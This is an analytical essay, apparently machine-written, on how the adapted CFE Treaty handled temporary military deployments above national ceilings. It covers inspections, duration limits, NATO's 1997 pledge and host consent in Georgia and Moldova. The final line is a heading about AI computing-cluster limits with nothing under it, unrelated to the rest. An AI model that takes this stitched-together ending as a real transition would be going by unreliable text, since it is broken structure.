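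It is uncertain whether states would have obeyed these rules. The parties had carried out almost 4,000 inspections under the 1990 treaty by 1999, according to Dunay and Zellner, but states did not always admit inspectors as required. Osváth mentions several attempted inspections over the years, and Spain and Moldova reported the latest failure to the Joint Consultative Group in February 2000. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that Russia found the treaty's inspections too intrusive and tried to foil Western ones when it could.

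Dunay and Zellner criticized the adapted treaty's overall design as "cloaked in too many layers of exceptional rules". The reporting rules are a fair example, with separate timetables for notices, explanations and inspections of the same tanks. Dunay and Zellner also warned in 1999 that a long delay in bringing the treaty into force could damage the existing rules on information and inspection. Two years after Russia suspended the 1990 treaty, Kühn wrote in *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul* (2009) that transparency through data exchange and on-site inspections had become impossible.

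## How long a deployment could remain temporary

Article VII of the adapted treaty allowed a host to exceed its territorial ceiling "on a temporary basis" but set no maximum period. The omission was deliberate. NATO's proposal of June 1998 already contained the idea, and Dunay and Zellner report that the term "is not meant to be defined". The host had to keep reporting and accepting inspections until the excess ended.

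The negotiators did set time limits for other movements of equipment. The text published by the OSCE contains these:

| Activity | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Transit across any one country | 21 days |
| Transit across all countries on the way | 42 days in total |
| Equipment taken out of permanent storage | 42 days, or until the end of any industrial rebuild |
| Peace operation | As the UN or OSCE decision specifies |
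| Exercise above the ceiling | 42 days, then it counts as a temporary deployment |
| Temporary deployment above the ceiling | None |

The negotiators probably set no time limit on deployments because a government that calls in allied brigades does not know when the crisis will end. With a fixed limit, an adversary would also have known how long it had to wait. But an allowance without a time limit can work as a second, higher ceiling. Hungary could have had 1,294 tanks on its territory for years instead of 835. To raise its ceiling permanently by the same 459, it would have needed another state to lower its own ceiling by that number and every party to consent.

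The word "temporary" still had some legal meaning. A host had to report an "estimated duration" in its first notice, so it had to expect the excess to end. Openly announcing a permanent base above its ceiling would have broken Article VII. But the estimate was not binding. A host could report six months in the first notice and another six in a later update, and keep extending the deployment this way for as long as it could give a reason.

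### The 42-day rule for exercises

An exercise that kept a country above its ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment. The equipment did not have to leave, and the amounts allowed stayed the same because exercises and deployments shared one allowance.

The change of label mainly affected what states had to report. By day 43, the host had to send a new notice giving the purpose, size and estimated duration of the excess, the states involved and the area. Each visiting state had to report its own numbers again. A further inspection became possible from day 60, and the host and visiting states had to start updating their explanatory report every two months.

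Before an exercise, the host had to give the dates on which the excess would begin and end, but for a temporary deployment it only had to estimate how long the excess would last. A host whose exercise overran could therefore reclassify it as a temporary deployment and replace the end date with an estimate.

The rule also covered "successive military exercises", so a host could not run six-week exercises back to back and count each one separately. How it applied to exercises with gaps between them is less clear. Suppose Norway exceeds its ceiling for 30 days during one exercise, returns to it for a week, and then exceeds it for another 20 days. The total is 50 days, but the longest unbroken excess is 30. The reference to successive exercises could support adding the two periods together. However, under the same clause the new status lasts as long as the ceiling "continues to be exceeded",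 which better fits counting only an unbroken excess.

### Inspections without an end date

Inspections could continue for as long as the host exceeded its ceiling. After the third, which could take place no earlier than day 180, the host had to accept another every 90 days. Over three years that would have come to 13 inspections, whether the deployment was basic or exceptional. The host had to pay for them, apart from the teams' travel to its point of entry, so it had a modest reason not to prolong a deployment.

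States could be exempt even from the duty to accept these inspections if a deployment was small. Under Section IX, paragraph 6, of the Protocol on Inspection, the exemption applied to an excess within the basic figures if the states involved had declared all the equipment at its actual temporary location in one exchange of information "and thereafter in each annual information exchange". A parallel rule in the Protocol on Information Exchange waived the detailed notice due by day 21 and the updates every 90 days.

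This waiver presupposes deployments that last more than a year. The annual data show where equipment is on 1 January, so a unit that appears in two successive exchanges has normally been in place for at least a year. In return for the waiver, the equipment would probably have been open to the ordinary inspections of declared sites, but a yearly quota limited these inspections.

The waiver seems to have been written for forces already abroad when the treaty took effect. Its first condition refers to an exchange under Section VII, paragraph 1(A), of the Protocol on Information Exchange, whereas other parts of that protocol place the annual exchange under paragraph 1(B). The paragraph 1(A) exchange was presumably a single one due at entry into force. The waiver also applied only to equipment "on the territory of another State Party", so Russia could not have used it for its own tanks in its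 flank area. The most likely candidate is Russia's equipment in Georgia, which Russia had promised to reduce to exactly the basic figures. If so, the negotiators were willing to treat a deployment older than the treaty as temporary.

### "But not years"

The United States had taken a much stricter position two years earlier. On 14 May 1997 President Clinton certified to Congress that his government had told all the other parties it would continue to interpret a temporary deployment as one lasting days, weeks or "at most, several months, but not years". Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Adoption of CFE Flank Document* (1997) reprints the message.

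The Senate had required this statement as Condition 11 of its approval of the Flank Document, the 1996 agreement that eased the limits on Russian forces on Russia's flanks. Senators were more worried about Russian troops in neighbouring countries than about the length of deployments in general. The Flank Document confirmed that Russia could seek its neighbours' permission for temporary deployments, and the United States had offered to act as an intermediary. Senator Richard Lugar said in the debate that members of both parties on the foreign relations committee were concerned about that offer (Congressional Record, 1997).

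Congress had earlier been less worried about temporary deployments. Kühn quotes a provision of September 1995 that listed them among the "adequate means" by which Russia could meet its claimed military needs in the flank zone. The provision concerned extra equipment in the zone as a whole, and Congress used it to argue that Russia should keep to the existing limits. By 1997 the Senate wanted to ensure that Russia could not use the same right to stay in Georgia or Moldova indefinitely.

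The American definition of "temporary" did not bind the other parties, since one state cannot settle a treaty's meaning for the rest by announcing its own reading. In a dispute, it would have been evidence of what the United States thought it had agreed to. The allies issued a joint statement with the United States related to another Senate condition, but it dealt with the host's consent and the use of equipment quotas, not duration. A joint statement by the United States and Azerbaijan a week later did not address duration either. There is no sign that Russia or any ally formally accepted the American definition or rejected it.

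The position in American law was disputed. During the debate, Senator Joseph Biden read out a Justice Department memorandum that summarised the Senate's view that a common understanding of a treaty had "the same binding effect as express provisions" in domestic law. On that view, a later president could not simply have adopted a looser definition. Clinton objected that Condition 11 and six other conditions purported to direct powers that the Constitution gave to the president alone, but said he would implement them without giving up that position.

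Condition 11 also required the United States to press for rules under which any state making a temporary deployment would tell the Joint Consultative Group its purpose and intended duration, and where the equipment came from and was going. The adapted treaty included most of this in its notices and explanatory reports, but it did not include the Senate's time limit. The United States had co-sponsored the 1998 proposal that left "temporary" undefined. Without the limit, both the United States and Russia were free to stay longer than the Senate's definition allowed.

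American interests had also changed. In the 1997 debate, Lugar worried that limits on foreign equipment in Central Europe would give new NATO members "second-class citizenship", and he suggested that provisions for temporary deployments in emergencies might solve this. A definition of "temporary" that ruled out deployments lasting years would have restricted those deployments too, so a limit of a few months was harder to insist on than it had been when the troops in question were Russian.

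The Senate's condition referred to the treaty then in force, so it is uncertain whether it would have governed Article VII of the adapted treaty. The Senate could have attached a similar condition to the adapted treaty, but no president submitted that treaty for its approval. In October 1999, James Rubin complained about how long Russia had been over its flank limits. His complaint was consistent with the American definition of "temporary", but Russia did not have to accept that definition.

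### When one unit replaces another

A continuous rotation can keep forces in place for years even if no soldier stays longer than a few months, because a new unit replaces each one that goes home. This raises the question of whether the rotation is one long deployment or a series of short ones.

The American definition of 1997 leaves it unclear whether a series of consecutive tours would count as temporary. Each tour of six or nine months could pass as "several months", however many followed. But the same statement committed the United States to reject any use of the right to justify deployments "on a permanent basis", and an endless series of tours comes close to that.

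The adapted treaty was clearer, because it counted the equipment on a territory, not the units that owned it. Suppose that Hungary is at its ceiling and hosts 50 American tanks for six months. If 50 others arrive before the first leave, Hungary stays above its ceiling and the inspection schedule continues. If soldiers rotate but use the same tanks, the count would not change.

A gap between the units would have restarted the count of days. If the first 50 tanks left a day before the next arrived, Hungary would have had to announce that it was back within its ceiling and then report a new excess. With six-month tours, Hungary would have gained little from this, since the first inspection of each new deployment could take place on day 30. An alliance could in theory have avoided these inspections by swapping tanks every four weeks, but that would have been extremely expensive.

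Rotation mattered under Article VII only if the equipment exceeded the ceiling. Allied forces that fit within a host's ceiling could legally stay indefinitely, although a separate political promise restricted permanent forces within the ceilings.

### NATO's pledge on "substantial combat forces"

NATO and Russia signed the Founding Act, a political agreement on their future relations, on 27 May 1997. NATO said in the Act that, in the "current and foreseeable security environment", it would rely on its ability to reinforce its members rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". This pledge reassured Russia about the countries that were about to join NATO. NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) introduces William Alberque's study of the pledge and describes the pledge as a bridge between the negotiations on the adapted treaty and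 the enlargement of 1999.

Article VII gave exact amounts of equipment but no time limit, while the pledge in the Founding Act ruled out permanent stationing and gave no amounts. A deployment could comply with the pledge by being either small or temporary, but the Founding Act did not define "substantial" or "permanent". It also did not specify who would decide whether the security environment had changed.

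The first serious test came in Romania and Bulgaria, which agreed in 2005 and 2006 to let American units rotate through bases there for training. In a speech in Munich in February 2007, President Putin complained about American forward bases with up to 5,000 troops each. Russia also included the planned deployments in the list of grievances it published that July, when it announced that it would suspend the CFE Treaty.

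Dunay and Zellner recount that Romania questioned its status as a flank state during the adaptation talks, because flank states could not host exceptional deployments and it feared this would hurt its chances of joining NATO. NATO denied any connection, and Romania did not pursue the matter. The American training units would still have had to be very large to use up the basic allowance that Romania and Bulgaria each had.

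Russia was unsure whether the bases broke the pledge. In December 2009 a Russian diplomat, Yuriy Gorlach, told American officials that Moscow did not know whether the bases held "substantial combat forces" but feared that they could in future, according to the US Embassy in Moscow's *Cable 09MOSCOW3139* (2009). The following year a source at NATO headquarters told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, which the Atlantic Council quoted, that Russia did consider the rotating forces substantial, though Washington did not. Gorlach's account is the better guide to the Russian position because it came from the ministry concerned. Russia wanted a number because of the uncertainty and fear he described.

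### Russia's definition of 2009

Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov gave NATO a draft treaty containing such a number on 4 December 2009. The US Mission to NATO's *NATO-Russia* (2009), a cable to Washington, reproduces the text. Under the draft, Russia and the states that had belonged to NATO in May 1997 would not permanently station substantial combat forces elsewhere in Europe beyond those already there on 27 May 1997.

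The draft then defined both of the disputed terms:

- Permanent stationing included any temporary deployment of more than 42 days in a calendar year.
- A force was substantial if it was a combat brigade or larger, or had more than 41 tanks, 188 ACVs or 90 artillery pieces. There were similar thresholds for aircraft and helicopters.

In the adapted treaty, an exercise became a temporary deployment after 42 days, whereas under the draft a temporary deployment became permanent stationing after the same period. Nassauer (2016) concludes in *The 2009 Lavrov Treaty* that this definition clearly came from discussions about the CFE Treaty. The draft was far more restrictive than Article VII, however. An ally that kept 42 tanks in Poland for 43 days in one year would have broken the draft treaty, even if Poland was well below its territorial ceiling.

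The limit on days applied to the whole calendar year, so it would have restricted rotations and repeated visits better than a limit on each deployment. But because the count restarted each January, a brigade that arrived on 20 November could have stayed until 11 February, a total of 84 days, without spending more than 42 in either year. The text was also unclear about the area to which the figures applied. Its reference to forces "on the territory of all the other States in Europe" could mean 41 tanks in each country or 41 in all of them together.

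Larger or longer deployments were possible in "exceptional cases", but only if every party consented. The negotiators had left this veto out of Article VII. *Cable 09MOSCOW3003* (2009), from the US Embassy in Moscow, records that Gorlach told the Americans the draft merely made the 1997 pledge legally binding. That description was unfair, because the pledge had no numbers, no time limit and no requirement for Russia's consent.

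The American mission called the draft a "non-starter" and thought Russia might hope to divide the alliance. NATO officials saw the draft as an attempt to regain influence over Eastern Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *Report NATO to Reject Russian Security Plan*. At the time, NATO was also considering whether to extend its plan for defending Poland to the Baltic states, and Nassauer writes that some members suspected Russia of trying to prevent the extension.

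Some opponents rejected the idea of a shared definition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian President Medvedev Submits Draft Security Architecture Treaty* argued that even negotiating with Russia over how many troops the new members could host would make them second-class allies. This argument has some force, because the old members would have faced no comparable talks about their own territory. But NATO had accepted limits for every member in the adapted treaty, and without an agreed figure for "substantial", each side could accuse the other of breaking the pledge. NATO and Russia still had no agreed figure in 2010, when Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, repeated that "substantial" could cover a brigade deployed permanently or temporarily, according to Space War's *Russia wants deal with NATO on troop deployment caps*.

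### Battalions and brigades after 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO decided at its Wales summit to keep forces in its eastern members on a rotating basis. In 2016 it announced four multinational battalions, one each for Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and they arrived the following year. Russia said this broke the pledge. NATO argued that the forces were neither permanent, because they rotated, nor substantial, because they were small.

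For the battalions, the argument from size was stronger. The NATO Defense College says none of the measures announced at the 2014 and 2016 summits approached the pledge's thresholds as the people who made it had understood them. In April 2016, Nassauer suggested judging NATO's plans against Russia's 2009 definition. A battalion with no more than 41 tanks would also have been within that definition's limits, provided its other weapons were. By its own standard, Russia would have had to accept that such a battalion could stay all year.

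American armoured brigades relied much more on rotation. According to the 2016 article *Challenges to NATO's security*, the United States announced in June 2015 that it would place about 250 armoured vehicles in Central and Eastern Europe, enough to equip a heavy brigade of up to 5,000 soldiers. The article says NATO was trying not to break the 1997 pledge openly. In January 2017 a full American armoured brigade arrived in Poland, and parts of it moved on to other countries. Other brigades then replaced it in turn, usually after about nine months.

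By the US Army's figures, that first brigade brought 87 tanks, 144 Bradley fighting vehicles and 18 self-propelled howitzers. The table compares it with the two sets of treaty figures:

| | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic allowance in the adapted treaty | 153 | 241 | 140 |
| Highest number allowed by Russia's 2009 draft | 41 | 188 | 90 |
| American brigade of January 2017 | 87 | 144 | 18 |

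The brigade's ACV figure counts only its Bradleys, so the full number under treaty rules would have been higher. The basic allowance was still generous. It would have covered the brigade's tanks almost twice over and its guns more than seven times, although analysts had described it as one brigade's equipment. Under the Russian draft, either the brigade's tanks or its status as a brigade would have been enough to make it substantial.

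The rotating US presence differed from a permanent garrison because each unit went home, and the United States could have ended the presence by not sending the next one, without closing a base or moving families. But which brigade owned the tanks mattered little to a neighbour counting them, and it would not have mattered under the adapted treaty, which counted the tanks in the country on any given day.

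Russia had made a similar promise in 1999 about Kaliningrad and Pskov. Wolfgang Richter, a German arms control specialist, noted that additional brigades had moved to western Russia but found no additional substantial combat forces permanently deployed in those two regions. Both sides could therefore claim to have kept to the wording of their promises while strengthening their forces nearby.

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NATO agreed to enlarge its battalions to brigades "where and when required". It had not fully done so by June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *European allies can boost NATO unity at the Ankara summit*, which urged European allies to station a full-strength brigade in each of the Baltic states. By then the multinational presence had lasted more than nine years, far longer than the "several months" that the United States had once considered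 temporary.

Germany went furthest, forming a new armoured brigade for Lithuania in 2025 with three main combat units, according to the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. BISI's *Germany’s Lithuania Brigade and the European Effort to Protect NATO’s Eastern Border* describes the brigade as permanently stationed. Grosswald's *Germany Forms Permanent NATO Armoured Brigade in Lithuania* reported plans to integrate Germany's part of the rotating battalion into it from February 2026. The brigade is neither rotating nor small, so NATO's two earlier defences do not apply. NATO's remaining defence is that its Founding Act pledge depended on a security environment that no longer exists. The Alphen Group's *TAG Transatlantic Compact* (2024), a set of recommendations by security experts, instead urged the allies to renounce the Act.

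Permanent stationing also creates a burden that rotation spreads more widely. ECFR's *Blueprints on the border* points out that Germany drew largely on existing battalions, which left gaps in the formations they came from. A state that has to strip its other units to keep a brigade abroad has reason to limit how long the brigade stays, regardless of any treaty.

Article VII would not have covered forces in Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, because the three states were never parties to either version of the treaty and so had no territorial ceilings to exceed. The adapted treaty applied only to the land territory of its parties, so German tanks sent to Lithuania would have left the treaty area and stopped counting even toward Germany's national ceiling. Dunay and Zellner hoped in 1999 that Baltic accession would have a stabilizing effect. Richter (2019), in *Erneuerung der konventionellen Rüstungskontrolle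 in Europa*, found that the CFE Treaty had no stabilizing effect in the Baltic region, where NATO and Russian forces faced each other most closely.

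## The consent of the host state

Under Article VII, a deployment above a ceiling could last for years, but only while the host state agreed to it. Consent was a formality for Poland or Norway, which would have invited their allies in. Georgia and Moldova, however, still had Russian troops and bases from Soviet times and wanted a clear right to refuse.

### What counted as consent

Article I, paragraph 3, of the adapted treaty, as published by the OSCE, allowed a state to have treaty-limited equipment on another party's territory only in conformity with international law, the "explicit consent" of the host, or a relevant resolution of the UN Security Council. The host had to consent in advance, and its consent had to remain in effect. Article XIII, paragraph 1 bis, applied this rule to temporary deployments, exercises, transit and foreign equipment within the ceiling.

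Host states expressed their consent through the notices they sent to the other parties. If, for example, Russia reported 100 tanks in Georgia and Georgia reported none, the other parties could see that Georgia had not consented to them.

A host could also withdraw its consent. The treaty set no notice period and gave the visiting force no time to leave, so the continued presence of its equipment would have been a breach immediately. In practice, the two governments would have had to agree on a timetable for removing it.

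Article I joins its three grounds for the presence of foreign forces with "or", so a state could have claimed that international law alone justified its presence without the host's consent, for example in self-defence. That argument would have been hard to win, because international law normally requires consent anyway.

Article V covered foreign equipment present without the host's consent. A host had to keep its own weapons and any foreign ones "that it permits to be present" within the ceiling, while the visiting state had to ensure that its weapons did not take the total over it. If Moldova had filled its ceiling of 210 tanks and Russia had kept another 50 there without permission, only Russia would have breached the ceiling. If the host had also been responsible for uninvited weapons, Moldova would have had to give up 50 of its own tanks to make room for them.

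The 1990 treaty had a consent rule in Article IV, paragraph 5. The US defence official Walter Slocombe told the Senate that a state would violate the treaty if it stationed forces on another party's territory without permission. His testimony was published alongside that of Davis (1997) in *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty Flank Document*. The adapted treaty replaced that article. The new rule was more precise about how a host consented and expressly covered short visits, but it applied only to treaty-limited equipment. An infantry battalion with only rifles and trucks could have stayed without the host's consent and not broken the rule, although general international law would still have required that consent.

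### "To the maximum extent possible"

The demand for a stricter rule on consent grew out of the Flank Document in the 1996 CFE Review Conference text. Section IV gave Russia the right to use the treaty's provisions on temporary deployment "to the maximum extent possible", inside and outside its territory. It also let Russia seek part of its neighbours' weapons quotas, which the Soviet successor states had agreed at Tashkent in 1992. Both required "free negotiations" and full respect for the neighbours' sovereignty.

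Taken alone, Section IV gave Russia little more than a right to ask. But Section I required all parties to cooperate "to the maximum extent possible" in carrying out the document, so if a neighbour refused a request, Russia could have accused it of failing to cooperate. Russia's note approving the document in May 1997 suggested this argument. According to the declarations recorded with the CFE Review Conference document, the note called the cooperation of all parties in making full use of these possibilities the foundation of the document's viability.

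Azerbaijan got the clearest protection. When the parties adopted the document, the CFE Review Conference chairman stated that its provisions on temporary deployment and quotas "will not be used in the context of the Azerbaijan Republic". Azerbaijan had no Russian troops on its territory but was still uneasy. A presidential adviser, Vafa Guluzade, warned that the changes would give Russia an exclusive right to station troops in former Soviet territories, according to the Jamestown Foundation (1997). His warning overstated what the text allowed. Azerbaijan also worried about weapons that Russia had covertly delivered to Armenian forces, which a consent rule could not address.

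Moldova said that its constitution, which proclaims permanent neutrality, ruled out even a temporary deployment. Georgia insisted on free negotiation and respect for its own constitution. When its parliament approved the document in May 1997, it also asked the parties to define "temporary deployment" by purpose, frequency, duration and location. Until they did, Georgia would not negotiate a deployment except for peacekeeping or exercises.

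The Flank Document limited Russian equipment across the whole of the old Soviet flank zone, which included Crimea and other parts of southern Ukraine. A limit on Russian tanks in Crimea could imply that Russia was entitled to have some there, so on 15 May 1997 Ukraine declared that nothing in the document expressed its consent and that it could withdraw any consent it did give. The day before, Russia had stated in its note approving the document that reservations by other states had no effect on its rights.

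The adapted treaty met many of these concerns:

| Concern in 1996 and 1997 | Answer in the adapted treaty |
|---|---|
| Russia might read consent into a general agreement | The host had to consent explicitly and in advance |
| A host might be unable to withdraw its consent | Consent had to remain in effect |
| "Temporary deployment" had no defined purpose, duration or location | The host had to report all three, but there was no maximum duration |
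| Some states could not accept any deployment | A host could refuse |

### The Senate and the allied statement

The four states found support in the US Senate, where many members distrusted the American offer to act as an intermediary between Russia and its neighbours. Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the offer was meant to reassure the smaller states that any agreement would be voluntary. Some Republicans feared that the United States would instead press those states to accept Russian troops.

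Some also suspected that the concessions to Russia were made in exchange for NATO's enlargement. Walkling, in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*, quotes Senator Joseph Biden asking officials, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" The officials replied that without a flank agreement Russia would face no limits there. Davis added that the document let Russia use only the flexibility every party already had.

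The Senate approved the document by 100 votes to none on 14 May 1997, with conditions that appear in the Congressional Record (1997). The first three concerned consent:

- The United States would keep seeking the immediate withdrawal of Russian forces from any former Soviet state that had not fully agreed to their presence.
- Before ratification, the president had to certify that all 16 NATO members had issued a joint statement on consent.
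- In any talks it helped to arrange, the United States had to protect the right of Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine to refuse a deployment or a transfer of quotas, or to attach conditions.

The allies had already issued the joint statement in Vienna on 8 May. According to President Clinton's certification, reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy, the statement affirmed that the Flank Document gave no state the right to station or temporarily deploy equipment without the host's "freely expressed consent". Quota transfers also needed the free consent of every state concerned, and each state kept the right to use its own quota in full.

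Azerbaijan obtained a separate joint statement with the United States. It repeated these points and supported Azerbaijan's exclusion from Section IV. The United States also accepted that even a temporary foreign presence in Azerbaijan would need an agreement that complied with the country's constitution. Disarmament Diplomacy dates the statement to 21 May, but the depositary's record shows that both governments had submitted it by 15 May, the deadline for approving the Flank Document.

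These assurances helped bring the document into force. The Jamestown Foundation's *CFE Treaty* reports that Moldova's foreign ministry told parliament that the Senate's conditions met the country's concerns, and that parliament ratified on the last day. This guarantee was weak because the Senate could bind an American president but not Russia. But the conditions made it harder for Washington to trade away a neighbour's right to refuse.

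### Moldova refuses

In Istanbul in November 1999, Moldova formally renounced the right to receive a temporary deployment, citing its constitution. It gave up the basic allowance for forces from any country, including those it might later want to host. Because the renunciation was a political declaration, a later government could have reversed it, but only after resolving the constitutional objection.

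Russia already had forces in Transdniestria, a breakaway region in eastern Moldova. Russia and Moldova had signed a withdrawal agreement in 1994, but it never entered into force. In Istanbul, Russia promised to remove or destroy its treaty-limited equipment in Moldova by the end of 2001 and to withdraw all its forces by the end of 2002.

Russia kept the first promise. Lachowski notes that the OSCE's ministers confirmed this in December 2001. But the troops remained, and according to the Arms Control Association, so did some 42,000 tons of other weapons and ammunition. In 2005 the Helsinki Commission, an American government body that monitors OSCE commitments, estimated that about 1,300 troops were still there.

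The consent rule in the adapted treaty would have given Moldova little help with the Russian troops on its territory, because Russia had already removed its treaty-limited equipment. Moldova could still rely on the broader consent rule in the 1990 treaty, on general international law and on Russia's promise in Istanbul to withdraw the troops.

At the Istanbul summit, the OSCE states also weakened their own demand for complete withdrawal. In the same declaration, they noted the "positive role" of the joint peacekeeping forces in Transdniestria, which included Russian soldiers. Russia could cite this to defend keeping at least some of its troops there.

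### Georgia agrees, without a date

Georgia, by contrast, promised in its joint statement with Russia of 17 November 1999 to grant Russia the right to a basic temporary deployment at the bases in Batumi and Akhalkalaki. Russia promised to close its other two bases, at Vaziani and Gudauta, by 1 July 2001. The two governments were to settle during 2000 how long the bases in Batumi and Akhalkalaki would operate.

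Georgia had thus accepted the size of the deployment and its two locations before it knew how long the deployment would last, although its parliament had asked in 1997 for the duration to be defined. Under the adapted treaty, if Georgia's own army had filled its ceiling, Russia's 153 tanks would also have used up the whole allowance for temporary deployments, and no other ally could have sent any tanks.

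Georgia's consent was explicit but may not have been freely given, because Russian forces were already there when it signed. In 1997 the Jamestown Foundation had described Georgia as having accepted Russian troops under duress, which let Moscow cite its "consent". Georgia did better in the Istanbul statement than that suggests, because it obtained a reduction in Russian equipment and dates for closing two bases. But it also promised Russia a right to remain while the talks continued, which gave Russia little reason to hurry.

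The talks lasted until 2005. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia first estimated it would need 15 years to leave, while Georgia insisted three should be enough. In a report archived by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, Georgia's foreign minister, Salome Zourabichvili, recalled that Russia had originally demanded 11 years. By early 2005 Russia was asking for four years. That March the Georgian parliament voted unanimously to outlaw the Russian military presence unless Moscow withdrew all its troops.

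On 30 May the two foreign ministers agreed that Russia would complete its withdrawal during 2008. In the report archived by UNHCR, Zourabichvili said that Akhalkalaki would close by 1 October 2007 and Batumi in 2008. Jamestown Foundation's *Breakthrough in Georgia-Russia Negotiations on Troop Withdrawal* described the agreement as a major success for Georgia, because Russia had dropped demands for compensation that would have delayed its departure indefinitely. It also warned that follow-up agreements might contain loopholes. Civil Georgia's *Russo-Georgian Joint Declaration* reports that Russia could not rotate weapons or equipment during the withdrawal, so it could not replace old tanks with new ones.

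Military officials signed the detailed agreements on 31 March 2006, as Socor (2006), in *Agreements Signed on Russian Military Withdrawal from Georgia*, reports. The four bases named in the Istanbul statement ended up as follows:

| Base | Agreed in Istanbul | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vaziani | Close by 1 July 2001 | Russia withdrew its equipment |
| Gudauta | Close by 1 July 2001 | Russia declared it closed in November 2001, but Georgia disagreed |
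| Akhalkalaki | Temporary deployment, duration to be settled in 2000 | Russia handed it over on 27 June 2007 |
| Batumi | Temporary deployment, duration to be settled in 2000 | Russia handed it over on 13 November 2007 |

Civil Georgia's *Russia Finalises Pullout of Batumi Military Base* reports that the last trainload of equipment left Batumi on 15 November 2007. This was almost a year ahead of schedule and two days before the eighth anniversary of the Istanbul statement.

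Russia moved part of its equipment at Akhalkalaki to its base at Gyumri in Armenia, according to Oneindia (2007). Georgia's parliament had objected in 1997 to the massing of foreign forces near Georgia's borders, with Russian forces in Armenia in mind. But the consent rule required only Armenia's agreement, so Georgia and Azerbaijan had to rely on Armenia's territorial ceilings to limit what Russia could place next to them.

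### Gudauta

Gudauta was harder to settle because it lies in Abkhazia, a region that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. When Russia announced it had closed the base, its foreign ministry thanked the Abkhaz authorities for their help. According to Interfax's *Russian military wraps up withdrawal from Gudauta*, the ministry also said peacekeepers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, would use some of the installations.

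About 300 Russian troops remained. Russia said they were peacekeepers and that its promise to withdraw did not cover them, according to the Arms Control Association. Georgia said the base was still open and asked for international observers to check. In November 2007, the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Solders Leave South Georgia, Others Deployed in the North* reported that Russia had still not handed over the base and that peacekeepers were using it.

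The adapted treaty exempted peace operations only if the UN or OSCE had decided on them, so a CIS decision alone would not have exempted the troops as peacekeepers. Even an exempt operation needed a legal basis under Article I, such as Georgia's consent or a Security Council resolution. As in Moldova, however, this rule applied only to treaty-limited equipment. If the 300 soldiers had none, Georgia would have had to rely on the Istanbul statement, in which Russia had promised to disband the base.

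The Abkhaz forces had their own heavy weapons, which Georgia refused to count toward its quota. Article IV of the adapted treaty required every treaty-limited weapon to be under some state's control. If a state could not exercise that control, any party could take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group or a conference of the parties, but the state's inability did not in itself release it from its obligations. The other governments could therefore discuss the weapons in Abkhazia, but they could not count or remove them without access to the region.

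### How consent came to block ratification

NATO's conditions for ratifying the adapted treaty grew broader, a change Lachowski traces through the alliance's communiqués. In December 1999 the allies asked for compliance with the treaty's limits, which mainly concerned Russia's forces in the North Caucasus. By May 2000 they also referred to the commitments in the Final Act of 1999. In later communiqués they demanded full implementation, and some governments insisted that this included the withdrawal from Moldova. Once Russia had reduced its forces in the North Caucasus, Georgia and Moldova were the remaining obstacles.

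Russia objected, with some justification, that the withdrawals were separate from the treaty. The Agreement did not make its entry into force depend on them, and the deadline for withdrawing troops from Moldova appeared in the OSCE's summit declaration, which the Final Act only refers to. In the Final Act, all thirty states had also undertaken to "move forward expeditiously" with ratification.

But the same sentence of the Final Act stressed full implementation of the existing treaty, which already required the host's consent. NATO's *Statement by the Secretary General on agreement between Russia and Georgia* (2005) described that year's agreement as a step towards resolving questions of compliance with this requirement. On this view, NATO was asking Russia to respect a rule that had bound it since the 1990 treaty took effect. Russia was also not opposed to linkage in principle. In its note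 of May 1997, it had tied its own restraint on the flank to limits on NATO's forces, and Poland had complained of "artificial and unfounded linkages".

NATO had the better legal argument, since no state was obliged to ratify by a particular date, but it is less clear whether holding out for so long was wise. By late November 2007 Russia had left Batumi and Akhalkalaki and removed its treaty-limited equipment from Moldova. Its foreign ministry said the withdrawal from Georgia was complete (RIA Novosti 2007). In testimony to the Helsinki Commission (2007) that month, Georgia acknowledged progress but called full implementation a "necessary precondition" for ratifying. The outstanding issues were Gudauta and the troops and ammunition in Transdniestria.

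Russia suspended the 1990 treaty less than a month after the last train left Batumi. NATO had delayed ratification to press for Russian withdrawals. This probably contributed to the 2005 agreement, although Georgia's threat to outlaw the bases was a more immediate cause. Because of the delay, the stricter consent rule that Georgia and Moldova had wanted never took effect.

### What the rule could do for a weak host

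A host state's right to refuse is most useful before foreign troops arrive. A state that sends tanks across a border without permission commits an obvious breach, and under the adapted treaty it could not have claimed they were a temporary deployment unless the host had given notice. Azerbaijan was in the best position to benefit from this right because it had no Russian bases to remove.

Once foreign troops are present, the host state has to secure their departure. Moldova consistently and publicly refused its consent, and Russian soldiers remained. Georgia offered limited consent and, after years of negotiation, recovered Batumi and Akhalkalaki, but not Gudauta, which was covered by the same statement. Control of the land probably explains these outcomes better than the host's approach to consent. By 2005 Georgia's government controlled the territory around the two bases that Russia gave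 up. Separatist authorities who wanted the Russians to stay controlled Gudauta and Transdniestria.

A weak state may also be unable to refuse a deployment. The allied statement of 1997 required "freely expressed" consent, but the adapted treaty required only "explicit" consent. A government that gave in to threats could have sent all the correct notices, and the other parties would have had no procedure for testing whether it had agreed freely. They could have argued that coercion made the consent invalid under international law, but that would have been difficult if the host was too frightened to complain.

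Governments also have to agree on which state is the host. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia as an independent state and could claim that Abkhaz consent was enough. Most other states still regarded Abkhazia as part of Georgia, so they did not accept this.

Moldova's refusal to consent denied Russia a legal basis for keeping troops in Transdniestria and gave other governments grounds to criticise Russia and withhold ratification. However, Moldova could not enforce its refusal. In December 2011, after Russia had been outside the treaty's inspection system for four years, Moldova stopped sending it data and accepting its inspectors, but the Russian troops stayed.

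## Temporary exceptions to geographic limits on AI computing clusters

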